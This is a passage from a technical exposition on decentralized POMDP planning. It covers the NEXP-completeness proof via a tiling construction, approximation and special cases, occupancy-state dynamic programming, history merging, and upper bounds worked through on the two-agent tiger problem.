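For the 1,024 by 1,024 grid, the proof constructs a Dec-POMDP in which coin flips choose two positions on the grid during the first 40 steps, one bit per step. Each position has a ten-bit column number and a ten-bit row number. Agent 1 sees only the bits of the first position, and agent 2 sees only those of the second. The agents have nothing to decide during these steps, and every reward is 0.

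At the next step each agent names a tile for the position it saw, and the run ends. The team's reward is 0 if the two tiles pass these checks, and −1 if they fail any of them:

- If the two positions are the same, the tiles must be the same.
- If the first position is the top left corner, agent 1's tile must be $t_0$.
- If the second position is directly to the right of the first, the pair of tiles must be in $H$.
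- If the second position is directly below the first, the pair of tiles must be in $V$.

Most pairs of positions are far apart and pass whatever the agents name.

The translation is only useful if the Dec-POMDP's description is short too. There are 2⁴⁰ possible pairs of positions, too many for the states to store, so the state instead tracks how the two positions relate as their bits arrive. The bits come alternately from the two positions, column numbers before row numbers, with the lowest bit of each number first. To test whether the positions are equal, the state only has to record whether any two matching bits have differed. To test whether they are adjacent, it records how much of a particular pattern has appeared. Any number and its successor produce zero or more (1,0) pairs, then a single (0,1), then equal pairs. For example, columns 3 and 4 are 0011 and 0100 in binary, so the pairs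 of bits arrive as (1,0), (1,0), (0,1), (0,0).

The number of states then grows only as a power of $\log n$. Doubling the width of the grid quadruples the number of positions but adds four steps to the run and a modest number of states.

The agents have no such limit on memory. Each remembers every bit it saw, so its policy has a separate entry for each of the 1,048,576 positions. A policy is therefore a tiling, and a joint policy is a pair of tilings. Even with two types of tile, the number of possible policies for each agent has more than 315,000 digits.

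### Why a perfect score requires a consistent tiling

If a consistent tiling exists, both agents can memorise it in advance and name tiles from it. They then pass the checks for every pair of positions, so their expected reward is 0.

Conversely, suppose that some joint policy has an expected reward of 0. No reward is positive, so a reward of −1 never occurs under this policy. Every pair of positions comes up with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, so the agents must pass the checks for every pair. The check on equal positions forces their two tilings to be identical, and the other three checks ensure that this tiling is consistent. The team can therefore earn at least 0 exactly when a consistent tiling exists. A fast method for finding the best joint policy would thus also solve the tiling problem, and every other problem in NEXP, quickly.

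A single controller that saw both positions would not need a tiling. Consider a 4 by 4 grid with tiles A and B, where A belongs in the corner, $H$ contains only the pair "A, then B", and $V$ allows everything. No consistent tiling exists, because no tile may go to the right of a B. The controller can still earn 0 every time by answering "A, B" when the second position is directly to the right of the first and "A, A" otherwise. The best that separate agents can do is to fill every row with A, B, A, B, which breaks the rule at one join per row. They fail on four of the 256 pairs of positions and earn −1/64 on average. The controller does better because it can choose the tile for each position based on the other position, which a separate agent doesn't know.

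### What the result rules out

Robert Givan joined the three for a longer version of the paper in 2002. In it, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues place the problem in a sequence of classes, each of which contains the one before. P holds the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP holds those whose proposed solutions it can check in polynomial time, PSPACE those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and EXP those it can solve in exponential time. NEXP comes last. For horizons shorter than the number of states, the three planning problems compare as follows:

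| Model | Who chooses, and what they see | Complexity | Polynomial-time algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP (Markov decision process) | One agent, which sees the state | P-complete | Yes |
| POMDP | One agent, with partial observations | PSPACE-complete | Unlikely, but nobody has ruled it out |
| Dec-POMDP | Two or more agents, each with its own observations | NEXP-complete | No |

The "No" in the last row doesn't depend on an unproved belief such as P ≠ NP, as most hardness results do, because complexity theorists have proved that P differs from EXP, and so from NEXP. Nobody has proved that EXP differs from NEXP. If it does, as most theorists believe, the time needed to plan for teams grows faster than exponentially in the worst case. Listing all joint policies takes doubly exponential time, and the 2000 paper suggested that any exact method probably needs that much; the 2002 version makes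 only the weaker claim of faster-than-exponential growth. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that in October 2026 a machine-checked proof refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. The completeness result still stands, because the translation from tiling does not rely on that conjecture.

The 2002 version also shows that the difficulty does not come from hidden states. In the construction above, neither agent sees the state's record of how the two positions relate. The 2000 paper could remove this feature only by adding a third agent that sees everything but cannot act. With two agents, at least one would have to see the record and could then use it to choose its tile.

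Bernstein and colleagues solve this by changing the order of events. Each agent first names its tile and must then repeat its position bit by bit. The repeated bits are used to update the state's record of how the two positions relate. The state also stores one randomly chosen bit of each agent's position, which only the other agent sees. An agent that repeats its position wrongly risks a penalty, because it does not know which of its bits is stored. On the 1,024 by 1,024 grid, the whole run takes 44 steps.

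In this version the agents' observations, taken together, reveal the state exactly at every step. A single controller with those observations faces an ordinary MDP, which is solvable in polynomial time. Dividing the same observations between two agents makes the problem NEXP-complete.

### Is a nearly optimal policy easier to find?

An evaluator may accept a nearly optimal joint policy. On the large grid, a pair of tilings that fails on a single pair of positions loses only 2⁻⁴⁰, less than a trillionth. Finding the error by simulation would take about 1.1 trillion runs on average.

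A good approximation is easy to find for this construction. If both agents always name $t_0$, they pass the checks on equal positions and on the corner, and can fail only when the second position is directly to the right of the first or directly below it. That happens for 2,095,104 of the 1.1 trillion pairs, so the team earns at least −0.000002, and no policy can earn more than 0. The proof shows that it is hard to tell a perfect policy from a nearly perfect one, but it does not by itself rule out good approximations.

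Proving that a good approximation is hard to find requires a construction in which every imperfect policy does noticeably worse than a perfect one. Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein (2003), in *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems*, address this by modelling agents as the provers in an interactive proof, where a verifier puts separate questions to two provers who cannot talk to each other, then accepts or rejects their answers. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund showed in 1991 that every problem in NEXP has a protocol of this kind. The provers can always convince the verifier if the true answer is yes, but if it is no, they will probably fail, whatever strategy they agree on beforehand.

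With a reward of 1 for acceptance, the best achievable value is then either 1 or well below it, perhaps at most 0.5, so an estimate accurate to within 0.2 distinguishes the two cases. Turning a protocol into a Dec-POMDP takes care, because a verifier can store its questions, while the Dec-POMDP must do the checking with a small number of states. Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein conclude that some of the complexity bounds remain even for approximate methods. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, cite them for the result that even approximating the optimum stays in the NEXP range when the agents' combined observations reveal the state. So no efficient method can guarantee a small error on every problem, though one may do well on many.

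### Tasks without an end

With an infinite horizon, it is undecidable whether some joint policy earns at least $K$, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question correctly in every case. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved this for single agents in 1999, under several definitions of long-run value. Bernstein and colleagues note that the result extends to teams, because a POMDP is a Dec-POMDP with one agent. The problem is also undecidable for teams whose combined observations reveal the state, because any POMDP can be turned into such a team problem by adding a second agent that sees the state but has no influence on anything.

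With discounting, a finite plan can approximate the best infinite one. Rewards in the tiger problem range from −101 to 20, so with a discount factor of 0.9, everything after the first 90 steps can change the total by less than 0.1. A team that follows the best 90-step plan and then does anything is therefore within 0.1 of the optimum. A computer could find that plan in principle, but each agent would have about 10²⁷ observation histories to plan for. According to Oliehoek and Spaan, research on infinite horizons aims either for a guaranteed small error or for the best controllers of a given size.

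### Easier special cases

Goldman and Zilberstein looked for properties that make planning easier. Their example is a pair of robots that have to meet on a grid as soon as possible. Each robot knows its own location but cannot see the other or affect the other's movements or observations. They prove that in such problems, where transitions and observations are independent and the combined observations reveal the state, an agent needs only its current location and the time, and can forget the rest of its history.

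Policies then become much shorter. On a grid of 100 cells with 20 steps, a robot's policy needs at most 2,000 entries. A computer can check a proposed joint policy in polynomial time, and the problem is NP-complete. If the robots also have a single meeting place and every move carries the same penalty, planning takes only polynomial time, because each robot can take its own quickest route. A goal alone does not make planning easier than in the general case if the agents can affect each other's movements and observations.

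The saving depends on how the problem is described. These models list every local state an agent can be in, so a policy is not much longer than the problem description. The tiling task would fit the same form if each agent's position were a local state, but each agent would then have over a million of them, and the description would be exponentially longer than that of the original tiling problem.

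Small departures from independence can make the problem as hard as the general case. Allen and Zilberstein (2009), in *Complexity of Decentralized Control*, give the example of two people who interact only by sharing a rowboat. If one takes it across a stream, the other can no longer use it. Each person's rewards depend only on that person's own actions and surroundings, yet the general class of problems in which agents affect only which actions are available to others is NEXP-complete. So is the class in which rewards are independent but transitions and observations are not.

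The complexity also depends on the number of interactions between agents. Allen and Zilberstein consider agents that are independent except for certain events, such as one agent finishing a task that another needs. The problem is NEXP-complete if the number of such dependencies can grow in proportion to the number of states, but is in NP if it grows only logarithmically with the number of states.

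Deterministic dynamics simplify planning in another way. In *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics*, You, Schutz and colleagues (2026) study teams for which only the starting state is uncertain. A fixed joint policy then produces a single run from each starting state. A proposed solution has to specify actions only for the histories in those runs, and replaying them all to check it takes polynomial time if the horizon is short, which puts the problem in NP. But a planner must first find the policy, and You, Schutz and colleagues stress that the number of joint histories it may have to consider still grows exponentially.

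For single agents, recent work has found conditions under which approximate planning is fairly fast. In *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) assume that an agent can guess the state correctly from its latest observation with at least some fixed probability, whatever the state is. In the tiger problem, an agent that has just listened can guess correctly with probability 0.85. Over enough steps, at least one guess is almost certainly correct. The planner cannot identify which one, but it can keep a probability for each possibility and ignore most of what happened earlier. For a fixed guessing probability, planning takes quasipolynomial time, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. Dobson and colleagues cite an earlier argument that no method can do much better, but that argument assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which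 was refuted in October 2026, so the limit is now unproved.

Planning for teams remains hard under this condition. In the second version of the tiling task, the agents' combined observations identify the state with certainty, but the problem is still NEXP-complete because neither agent has all of them.

### How much the worst case matters in practice

Few real teams face what amounts to a tiling problem, and Allen and Zilberstein stress that NEXP-completeness describes only the worst case. Specialised methods have solved interesting examples from several of the classes they prove to be hard. They consider typical difficulty an important open question that may have no clear answer, because nobody has a good definition of an average planning problem. Even some cases of the tiling task are easy. On the checkerboard, each agent can name black when its row and column numbers add up to an even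 number and white otherwise, so it doesn't need to store a million entries.

The objection is right that a hardness proof does not predict how well a particular team will do, but it is weaker as a reply to question (b). One can support the claim that a team can earn at least $K$ by producing a joint policy and evaluating it. The claim that no team can earn more requires an argument that covers every joint policy, and no general method provides one efficiently. *Planning for Decentralized Control of Multiple Robots Under Uncertainty* (2014) observes that most methods that handle large problems make strong assumptions, such as a high degree of independence between agents, or offer no guarantee on the quality of their solutions, or both.

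The planner that You and colleagues propose for deterministic problems improves one agent's policy at a time, like the method of Nair and colleagues, so it may stop at a local optimum. In one of their tests, agents cross a grid of roads to reach their goals without knowing which roads are blocked. On the largest version, with two agents and more than 10 million states, the planner reached an average return of 873, compared with 531 for an earlier planner of the same type. An exact method ran out of memory on a version with about 2,600 states.

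On that smallest version, the new planner earned 913 and another planner earned 918, so the new planner's policy was not optimal. On the largest version, no optimum is available for comparison. Each agent receives 500 for reaching its goal and is penalised for every move, so no team can earn more than 1,000. The planner's policy is therefore at most 127 below the best possible value, but nobody knows how much of that gap a better joint policy could close.

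## A coordinator who sees no private observations: planning over occupancy states

The hardness proof rules out a method that is fast on every problem, but a planner can still do better than evaluating every joint policy. For a single agent, it can plan backwards over beliefs. This fails for teams because one joint belief can have several values. Backward planning does work for teams if the planner acts as an imaginary coordinator who knows only what every agent knows and chooses decision rules instead of actions.

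### Instructions that depend on private information

Suppose the two radio transmitters can both see a light that shows whether traffic is busy (each has a packet with probability 0.6) or quiet (probability 0.3). A transmitter's policy must now specify what to do with a packet when traffic is busy and when it is quiet, so each transmitter has four policies and the team has 16.

A coordinator who sees the light but neither buffer can tell each transmitter either "send if you have a packet" or "don't send". The first instruction has to be conditional because the buffer may be empty. This gives four pairs of instructions, and the coordinator can choose the best pair for each light separately, which takes 4 + 4 = 8 evaluations instead of 16. It is best for only one transmitter to send when traffic is busy, for a value of 0.60, and for both to send when traffic is quiet, for a value of 0.42.

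Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, call these instructions prescriptions, another name for decision rules. In their example, two agents see a shared signal, and each also sees a private signal before picking an action. Each signal and action has two possible values. There are 256 joint policies, but the coordinator compares only 16 pairs of prescriptions for each value of the shared signal, or 32 in total.

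No separate coordinator is needed, because its choice depends only on information all the agents share. Each transmitter can work out both prescriptions and follow its own. Conversely, a coordinator can reproduce any joint policy by prescribing the action each agent would take for each possible piece of private information, given what they all know. Nayyar and colleagues prove both directions, so the best coordinator achieves the same value as the best joint policy, unlike the controller of the centralised POMDP.

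Over several steps, the model of Nayyar and colleagues gives each agent a private memory, part of which it copies after every step to a shared memory that all can read. The coordinator then faces an ordinary POMDP. The hidden state consists of the state of the world and everything the agents hold privately, the actions are prescriptions, and the observations are the new entries in the shared memory. A belief over that hidden state is therefore all the coordinator needs for planning. (Researchers who study card games call it a public belief.)

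The same model covers agents that share everything after a delay, share at regular intervals, share only their actions, or share nothing. With a delay of one step, the only private information is each agent's latest observation. The coordinator can compute the joint belief from all the earlier information, which is why the joint belief is sufficient in that case.

Improving one agent's policy at a time, as Nair and colleagues do, would not reveal this structure. If agent 2's policy uses every detail of the shared memory, agent 1 may need every detail too, to predict what agent 2 will do. The agents can discard the other details without loss only if they all switch together to policies based on the coordinator's belief.

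### When the agents share nothing

In a standard Dec-POMDP the shared memory stays empty, so the coordinator knows only the model, the starting distribution and the decision rules it has chosen so far. Its belief is the occupancy state $\xi$, where $\xi(s,h)$ is the probability that the world is in state $s$ and the joint history is $h$.

Planning researchers also arrived at this distribution, while looking for a compact replacement for the past joint policy. In *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs*, Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues (2016) develop the theory they first presented at a conference in 2013. At the same conference, Oliehoek introduced a closely related distribution in *Sufficient Plan-Time Statistics for Decentralized POMDPs*.

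Let $d$ be a joint decision rule, so that agent $i$ takes action $d_i(h_i)$ at private history $h_i$, and write $a=d(h)$ for the resulting joint action. The next occupancy state $\xi^d$ gives each extended history the probability

$$\xi^d(s',hao)=\sum_s \xi(s,h)\,T(s,a,s')\,O(a,s',o),$$

and gives probability 0 to histories in which the agents did anything else. The expected reward for the step is

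$$R(\xi,d)=\sum_{s,h}\xi(s,h)\,R(s,d(h)).$$

Neither formula refers to earlier decision rules. Two past policies that lead to the same occupancy state therefore offer the same expected reward for every choice of $d$, and the same next occupancy state. Working backwards from the last step, where no reward remains, the most the team can still earn must also be the same. The occupancy state is thus a sufficient statistic for planning, and its optimal value satisfies

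$$V_t(\xi)=\max_d\big[R(\xi,d)+V_{t+1}(\xi^d)\big],\qquad V_H(\xi)=0.$$

Unlike the single-agent equation, this one does not average over the next observation, because the coordinator sees no observations and can compute the next occupancy state in advance. To obtain a joint policy, the planner starts from $b_0$, chooses the best decision rule, moves to the next occupancy state and repeats. The agents then receive their decision rules and act on their private histories, without needing to compute $\xi$.

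In the tiger problem, the cautious and hasty policies could produce the same events and still leave the team with different prospects, because their occupancy states differ. The probability that the tiger is on the right and all four sounds came from the right is 0.261 under the cautious policy. It is only 0.047 under the hasty policy, because agent 2 opens a door after first hearing "right". The probabilities for the history that actually occurred are the same under both policies. However, the coordinator has to choose one decision rule for all the histories together, so differences in the probabilities of other histories affect its choice.

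This construction gives a value to the coordinator's situation, averaged over everything that may have happened, but does not give an optimal value to a single joint history on its own. At the third step of the best three-step plan, the occupancy state has a value of 9.19, although the team will lose 100 in one of the histories it includes.

### The third step of the tiger problem

When the agents have each heard two sounds, there are 16 joint observation histories and two possible positions for the tiger, so the occupancy state contains up to 32 probabilities, while a joint belief contains two. A decision rule for one agent assigns one of three actions to each of the agent's four histories. Each agent therefore has 3⁴ = 81 possible rules, and the coordinator chooses among 81² = 6,561 joint decision rules. A controller that heard all the sounds would choose among nine joint actions.

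| Step | Probabilities in the occupancy state | Joint decision rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 81 |
| 3 | 32 | 6,561 |
| 4 | 128 | 43 million |
| 5 | 512 | 1.9 × 10¹⁵ |

The planner also has to repeat the maximisation for each occupancy state the team could reach. The number of these states depends on whether the histories include the agents' actions. If they do, two deterministic policies that prescribe different actions produce different distributions. Oliehoek therefore keeps only the state and the observation histories, which are enough when past policies are deterministic. Different policies can then share a distribution.

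At the second step of the tiger problem, the nine possible joint actions lead to only two distributions, one if both agents listened and one if either opened a door. At the third step, 729 past policies give 20 distributions, a number that Oliehoek found by computer but that is easy to check by hand. The third-step distribution depends only on the second-step distribution and on which pairs of first sounds lead both agents to listen again. Each agent may listen again after both sounds, only after "left", only after "right", or never. The first three options for each agent combine into nine patterns in which both sometimes listen, and if either agent never listens, there is a single tenth pattern in which they never both do. Each of the ten can follow either of the two second-step distributions, which gives 20.

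A planner that solves the three-step problem this way evaluates 9 + 2 × 81 + 20 × 6,561 = 131,391 decision rules, compared with 4.8 million joint policies. For the four-step problem, Oliehoek counted 4,520 distributions at the last step, so the planner makes about 2 × 10¹¹ evaluations, nearly all at that step, instead of 2 × 10¹⁴.

The benefit varies by problem. In a hotel benchmark, about 59,000 past policies produce only four distinct distributions at the third step, while in a firefighting benchmark all 729 produce different ones. Oliehoek added a check for repeated distributions to an existing planner, and its running time on the four-step hotel problem fell from 39.9 to 1.5 seconds. When the planner already had a tight upper bound to guide its search, the check made little difference.

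The occupancy state restores a proper value function, but the problem remains hard because the state and the maximisation are both large. In the tiling task, where each agent makes only one decision, a single maximisation is as hard as the original problem.

### Why the value is convex

A planner does not have to treat every occupancy state as a separate problem. Suppose that the team's policy $\pi$ for the remaining steps is fixed. The earlier recursion gives its value $V_\pi(s,h)$ for each state and joint history, and the expected future reward at an occupancy state is

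$$\sum_{s,h}\xi(s,h)\,V_\pi(s,h).$$

This is linear in $\xi$. According to *On Convex Optimal Value Functions For POSGs* (2023), the same holds in partially observable stochastic games, where agents may have conflicting rewards. When the reward is shared, the coordinator can choose whichever policy has the highest value at $\xi$. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so the optimal value is the maximum of finitely many linear functions, which makes it piecewise linear and convex. Smallwood and Sondik used the same argument for a single agent, with beliefs in place of occupancy states.

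To see what convexity means here, suppose that both agents have listened twice and have one step left, but their microphones may have been broken all along. If the microphones worked, the best decision rule is to open a door after two matching sounds, and it is worth 9.19. If they were broken, every sound was noise and the agents should listen, for −2. Each case has its own occupancy state. If the chances are even, the coordinator's occupancy state is halfway between the two:

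| Decision rule for the last step | Microphones worked | Microphones broken | Even chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door after two matching sounds | 9.19 | −37.88 | −14.34 |
| Always listen | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Best available | 9.19 | −2 | −2 |

In each of the first two rows, the last figure is the average of the other two because the value of a fixed rule is linear. The best value does not average in this way. A coordinator who knew whether the microphones worked could choose the right rule in each case and expect 3.60 on average, but without that knowledge it can expect only −2. The information is therefore worth 5.60 to the coordinator. Such information can never reduce the best value, so the best value at a mixture is never higher than the average of the best values at its parts.

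Dibangoye and colleagues use both properties to plan with bounds. The linear function for each policy the planner has evaluated gives a lower bound on the optimal value at every occupancy state for that time step. If the planner has upper bounds at two occupancy states, convexity makes their weighted average an upper bound at the corresponding mixture of the two states.

Their algorithm starts from $b_0$ and at each step picks the decision rule with the highest upper bound. It then works backwards through the occupancy states it visited, tightening the upper and lower bounds at each. It repeats this until the two bounds meet at $b_0$. The planner then has a joint policy and a proof that no other joint policy has a higher value, which answers question (b) exactly. On larger problems, the algorithm may run out of time or memory before the bounds meet.

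### Merging histories

An agent that has heard "left, right" in the tiger problem is in the same position as one that has heard "right, left". Both consider the tiger equally likely to be on either side, and both expect the same from their partner. Dibangoye and colleagues, building on earlier work on clustering, treat two private histories $h_i$ and $h_i'$ as equivalent if

$$\Pr(s,h_{-i}\mid h_i,\xi)=\Pr(s,h_{-i}\mid h_i',\xi)$$

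for every state $s$ and every combination $h_{-i}$ of the other agents' histories. Such histories have the same best action, since an agent's history helps it only by indicating the state and what the others have seen. A planner can therefore give them a single entry in the decision rule without lowering the optimum.

Merging the two mixed histories leaves each agent with three cases at the third step instead of four. The occupancy state shrinks from 32 probabilities to 18, and the number of joint decision rules falls from 6,561 to 729. The reduction grows with time, because as long as both agents have only listened, only the number of sounds each has heard from the left matters. At the fifth step, each agent therefore has five cases instead of 16, which leaves 50 probabilities instead of 512 and 59,049 joint decision rules instead of 1.9 × 10¹⁵.

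Dibangoye and colleagues give an example in which even more of the history becomes irrelevant. If agent 1 listens at the first step while agent 2 opens a door, the sounds that follow carry no information. All the histories therefore merge, and eight probabilities of 0.125 become two of 0.5.

Checking for equivalence can be slow because it compares distributions over states and the other agents' histories. Dibangoye and colleagues also propose a faster test, which merges histories that end in the same last $m$ actions and observations, with $m$ just large enough to ensure that merged histories are equivalent. This test misses some equivalent histories. For example, "left, left" and "right, left" end in the same sound but require different actions, so the planner must set $m$ to two steps. It then keeps "left, right" and "right, left" separate, even though they are equivalent.

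Merging equivalent histories has another drawback. Each occupancy state has its own groups, so a value function written in terms of them is no longer piecewise linear and convex. The planner has to translate between groupings before it can apply a bound from one occupancy state to another. The full algorithm, feature-based heuristic search value iteration (FB-HSVI), includes this translation and still finds an optimal policy in finite time.

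Merging histories and merging past policies help on different problems. Oliehoek notes that many histories are equivalent in two benchmarks, the broadcast channel problem and the recycling problem, in which robots collect cans. Yet most past policies in these benchmarks lead to different distributions. In the broadcast channel problem, 64 policies give 56 distinct distributions, and in the recycling problem, 729 give 441.

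### Compressing what an agent remembers

When too few histories are equivalent, a planner can merge others and accept some loss. In 2013, Liam MacDermed and Charles Isbell proposed one such method, belief compression. After each step, each agent replaces its latest information with one of a fixed number of internal labels. The planner chooses how to assign the labels to maximise the team's reward, even if another assignment would preserve more information about the state.

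At the third step of the tiger problem, three labels per agent are enough to keep the value at 9.19. With only two, the best value is 3.76. To achieve it, the agents agree on one door in advance, say the right-hand one, and each opens it only after hearing "left" twice. An agent that hears "right" twice has equally strong evidence but listens, because it has the same label as an agent that heard one of each. If the agents instead divide the doors, so that agent 1 may open only the right-hand door and agent 2 only the left-hand one, the value is 3.56. Their information about the tiger is just as good, but they can no longer open the same door together.

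A fixed number of labels also stops the occupancy state from growing. With two tiger positions and three labels per agent, it has at most 18 probabilities at every step, so the approach can handle tasks that never end. The labels act as memory, like the nodes of a finite-state controller, and in both cases the result is optimal only for the amount of memory allowed.

### Choosing decision rules one agent at a time

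Merging and compression reduce the number of histories, but the planner still has to choose a decision rule for every agent at once. Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024; presented at AAAI 2025) choose these rules one agent at a time in *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs*. The planner first selects agent 1's rule, adds the resulting action to agent 1's histories in the occupancy state, and then selects agent 2's rule. The agents still act simultaneously. Choosing the rules in sequence doesn't change the optimum, because maximising over both rules together gives the same result as maximising over one and then the other.

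Once agent 1's rule is fixed at the last step of the tiger problem, the planner can find agent 2's best action for each history separately. That takes 4 × 3 = 12 comparisons instead of 81 evaluations of complete rules. Choosing agent 1's rule is harder, because the best one depends on how agent 2 will act. Each of agent 2's 81 possible rules corresponds to one linear function, and for each the planner needs 12 comparisons to find agent 1's best rule. The total is 81 × 12 + 12 = 984 comparisons, whereas there are 6,561 joint decision rules.

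In the worst case, choosing all the rules at once takes a doubly exponential amount of computation. Peralez and colleagues show that each separate choice takes an amount polynomial in the size of the occupancy state and the number of linear functions. This is consistent with the hardness proof because the occupancy state still grows exponentially with time, and an exact choice may need as many linear functions as the remaining agents have decision rules.

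Their algorithm avoids that growth by keeping only one linear function per decision. It finds the best rule for one agent given a single assumption about what follows, so it could get stuck in a local optimum. To escape, it sometimes tries other rules and sometimes accepts a change that makes the policy worse. It approaches the optimum if it runs long enough, but it keeps no upper bound to show how close it is.

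Peralez and colleagues ran the algorithm for up to an hour on one processor core and reported the best of three runs. They compared it with a version that chooses all the rules at once and, for two agents, with values from FB-HSVI where these were available. Some of the results are:

| Problem | Agents | Horizon | One agent at a time | All at once | FB-HSVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | 10 | 15.18 | 15.18 | 15.18 |
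| Tiger | 2 | 20 | 30.37 | 30.37 | 28.75 |
| Tiger | 2 | 100 | 170.91 | 169.30 | 170.90 |
| Box pushing | 2 | 40 | 941.07 | 918.62 | 636.28 |
| Box pushing | 2 | 100 | 2,366.21 | 1,895.16 | not available |
| Mars | 2 | 100 | 255.18 | out of time | 249.92 |
| Recycling | 7 | 10 | 185.50 | out of time | – |
| Tiger | 5 | 4 | 3.84 | out of time | – |
| Tiger | 5 | 8 | −5.43 | out of time | – |
| Tiger | 5 | 10 | 2.41 | out of time | – |

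On all seven two-agent benchmarks, choosing one agent at a time did at least as well as both alternatives at every horizon for which they had a result. The largest gains were in box pushing. With more agents, the version that chooses all the rules at once often ran out of time, even at a horizon of two in the seven-agent recycling problem. Two standard learning methods finished on these larger teams but usually scored much lower than choosing one agent at a time. On the five-agent tiger problem at a horizon of ten, both scored below −120.

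The table also shows that a planner guaranteed to reach the optimum eventually may stop before it does. In the two-agent tiger problem, a team that followed the ten-step policy twice would earn about 30.36 over 20 steps, so FB-HSVI's 28.75 cannot be optimal.

The five-agent results have a larger gap of the same kind. The planner found a four-step policy worth 3.84 but an eight-step policy worth only −5.43. If the agents followed the four-step policy and then listened four times, they would earn −4.16. If they instead forgot what they had heard and followed either the same policy or its mirror image, they could earn at least 7.68 in total. The first four steps may leave the tiger more often on one side, but one of those two policies would still earn at least 3.84 from there. The planner's eight-step policy is therefore at least 13.1 below the optimum.

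## Upper bounds from agents who know more than they will

Comparing a policy with a better one shows the least by which it falls short of the optimum, which is 13.1 for the five-agent tiger policy. To limit how large the shortfall could be, an evaluator also needs a value that no joint policy can exceed. Evaluators usually get one by solving an easier problem, in which the agents receive information that they will lack during execution. Extra information cannot lower the best achievable value, so the optimum of the easier problem is at least as high as that of the real one.

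### Three easier problems

Oliehoek and Spaan compare three such relaxations. In each, $Q(b,a)$ is the value of taking joint action $a$ at joint belief $b$ and then acting optimally given the extra information. $R(b,a)$ is the expected immediate reward, and the future term is zero at the last step.

In $Q_{\mathrm{MDP}}$, everyone learns the true state after each step:

$$Q_{\mathrm{MDP}}(b,a)=R(b,a)+\sum_{s'}\Pr(s'\mid b,a)\,\max_{a'}Q_{\mathrm{MDP}}(s',a'),$$

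where $s'$ in place of a belief means certainty about the state.

In $Q_{\mathrm{POMDP}}$, the agents pool their observations at once, which gives the centralised POMDP:

$$Q_{\mathrm{POMDP}}(b,a)=R(b,a)+\sum_{o}\Pr(o\mid b,a)\,\max_{a'}Q_{\mathrm{POMDP}}(b^{a,o},a').$$

In $Q_{\mathrm{BG}}$, they pool their observations one step late. Each agent knows everything the team saw up to the previous step, but only its own part of the latest joint observation:

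$$Q_{\mathrm{BG}}(b,a)=R(b,a)+\max_{\beta}\sum_{o}\Pr(o\mid b,a)\,Q_{\mathrm{BG}}(b^{a,o},\beta(o)).$$

Here $\beta$ contains one rule per agent, which maps that agent's latest observation to an action. BG stands for Bayesian game, in which each player holds some private information. Oliehoek and colleagues show that $Q_{\mathrm{BG}}$ also exists for discounted tasks that never end, because applying the formula repeatedly converges to a single solution.

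### Why the bounds come in a fixed order

Oliehoek and Spaan prove that

$$Q^*\le Q_{\mathrm{BG}}\le Q_{\mathrm{POMDP}}\le Q_{\mathrm{MDP}}.$$

They order the problems by delay. Suppose every observation reaches the whole team $k$ steps late. A delay of zero gives $Q_{\mathrm{POMDP}}$, a delay of one gives $Q_{\mathrm{BG}}$, and a delay as long as the run gives the Dec-POMDP. A team with a short delay can wait before using what it receives, so it can copy any joint policy designed for a longer delay. The last inequality holds because a controller that sees the state can sample observations from the observation function and follow any policy meant for real ones.

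The position of the maximum in each formula reflects the same order. $Q_{\mathrm{POMDP}}$ allows a different joint action for each joint observation. $Q_{\mathrm{BG}}$ requires a single choice of $\beta$ before the sum, and agent 1's part of $\beta$ cannot depend on what agent 2 has just seen. In the Dec-POMDP, the same restriction applies to the agents' entire histories.

The bounds depend only on the joint belief, whereas the optimal value $Q^*$ also depends on the past joint policy. The tiger history that was worth −10.78 after the cautious policy and −6.75 after the hasty one has a single value under each bound: −4 under $Q_{\mathrm{BG}}$, 10.82 under $Q_{\mathrm{POMDP}}$ and 18 under $Q_{\mathrm{MDP}}$. A planner can therefore compute a bound once and reuse it for every past policy.

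Tighter bounds take more computation. $Q_{\mathrm{MDP}}$ needs only one value for each state, joint action and time step. $Q_{\mathrm{POMDP}}$ needs values for all the joint beliefs that the team could reach, and their number can grow exponentially with the horizon. $Q_{\mathrm{BG}}$ adds a choice among joint rules for acting on the latest observation, and the tiger problem has 81 such rules. Each further step of delay would square that number, to 6,561 and then 43 million.

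### The tiger problem with three kinds of help

With three steps left, the agents do best by listening first in all four versions of the problem, because opening the same door without listening earns −15 on average.

If they then learn where the tiger is, they open the treasure door for 20. The tiger moves, they learn its new position, and they earn another 20. The total is −2 + 20 + 20 = 38. (If they could also see the tiger before the first step, they would earn 60.)

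If they pool their sounds at once, they do best to listen twice, which gives them four sounds. They open the door on the side from which fewer sounds came, and listen again if the sounds are split two and two. The majority is right with probability 0.8905 and wrong with probability 0.0120, and a tie has probability 0.0975. The last step is therefore worth

$$0.8905\times 20-0.0120\times 50-0.0975\times 2=17.02,$$

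and the two listening steps bring the total down to 13.02.

If the agents pool their sounds one step late, each reaches the last step knowing both sounds that followed the first step, but only its own most recent sound. The two shared sounds agree with probability 0.745, and when they agree they are right with probability 0.97. Both agents then open the indicated door whatever they have just heard, for an expected reward of 17.89. If each agent instead listened whenever its own latest sound disagreed with the shared ones, they would open the door together less often, and the expected reward would be only 15.34. When the shared sounds disagree, one private sound is too weak to justify opening a door, so both agents listen, for a reward of −2. The last step is worth 0.745 × 17.89 − 0.255 × 2 = 12.82, and the total is 8.82.

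| What each agent knows at the last step | Value of the last step | Value of all three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Its own two sounds | 9.19 | 5.19 |
| Both agents' first sounds and its own second sound | 12.82 | 8.82 |
| All four sounds | 17.02 | 13.02 |
| The tiger's position | 20 | 38 |

Two shared sounds are worth more to the team than four private ones, since they let both agents open the same door with confidence.

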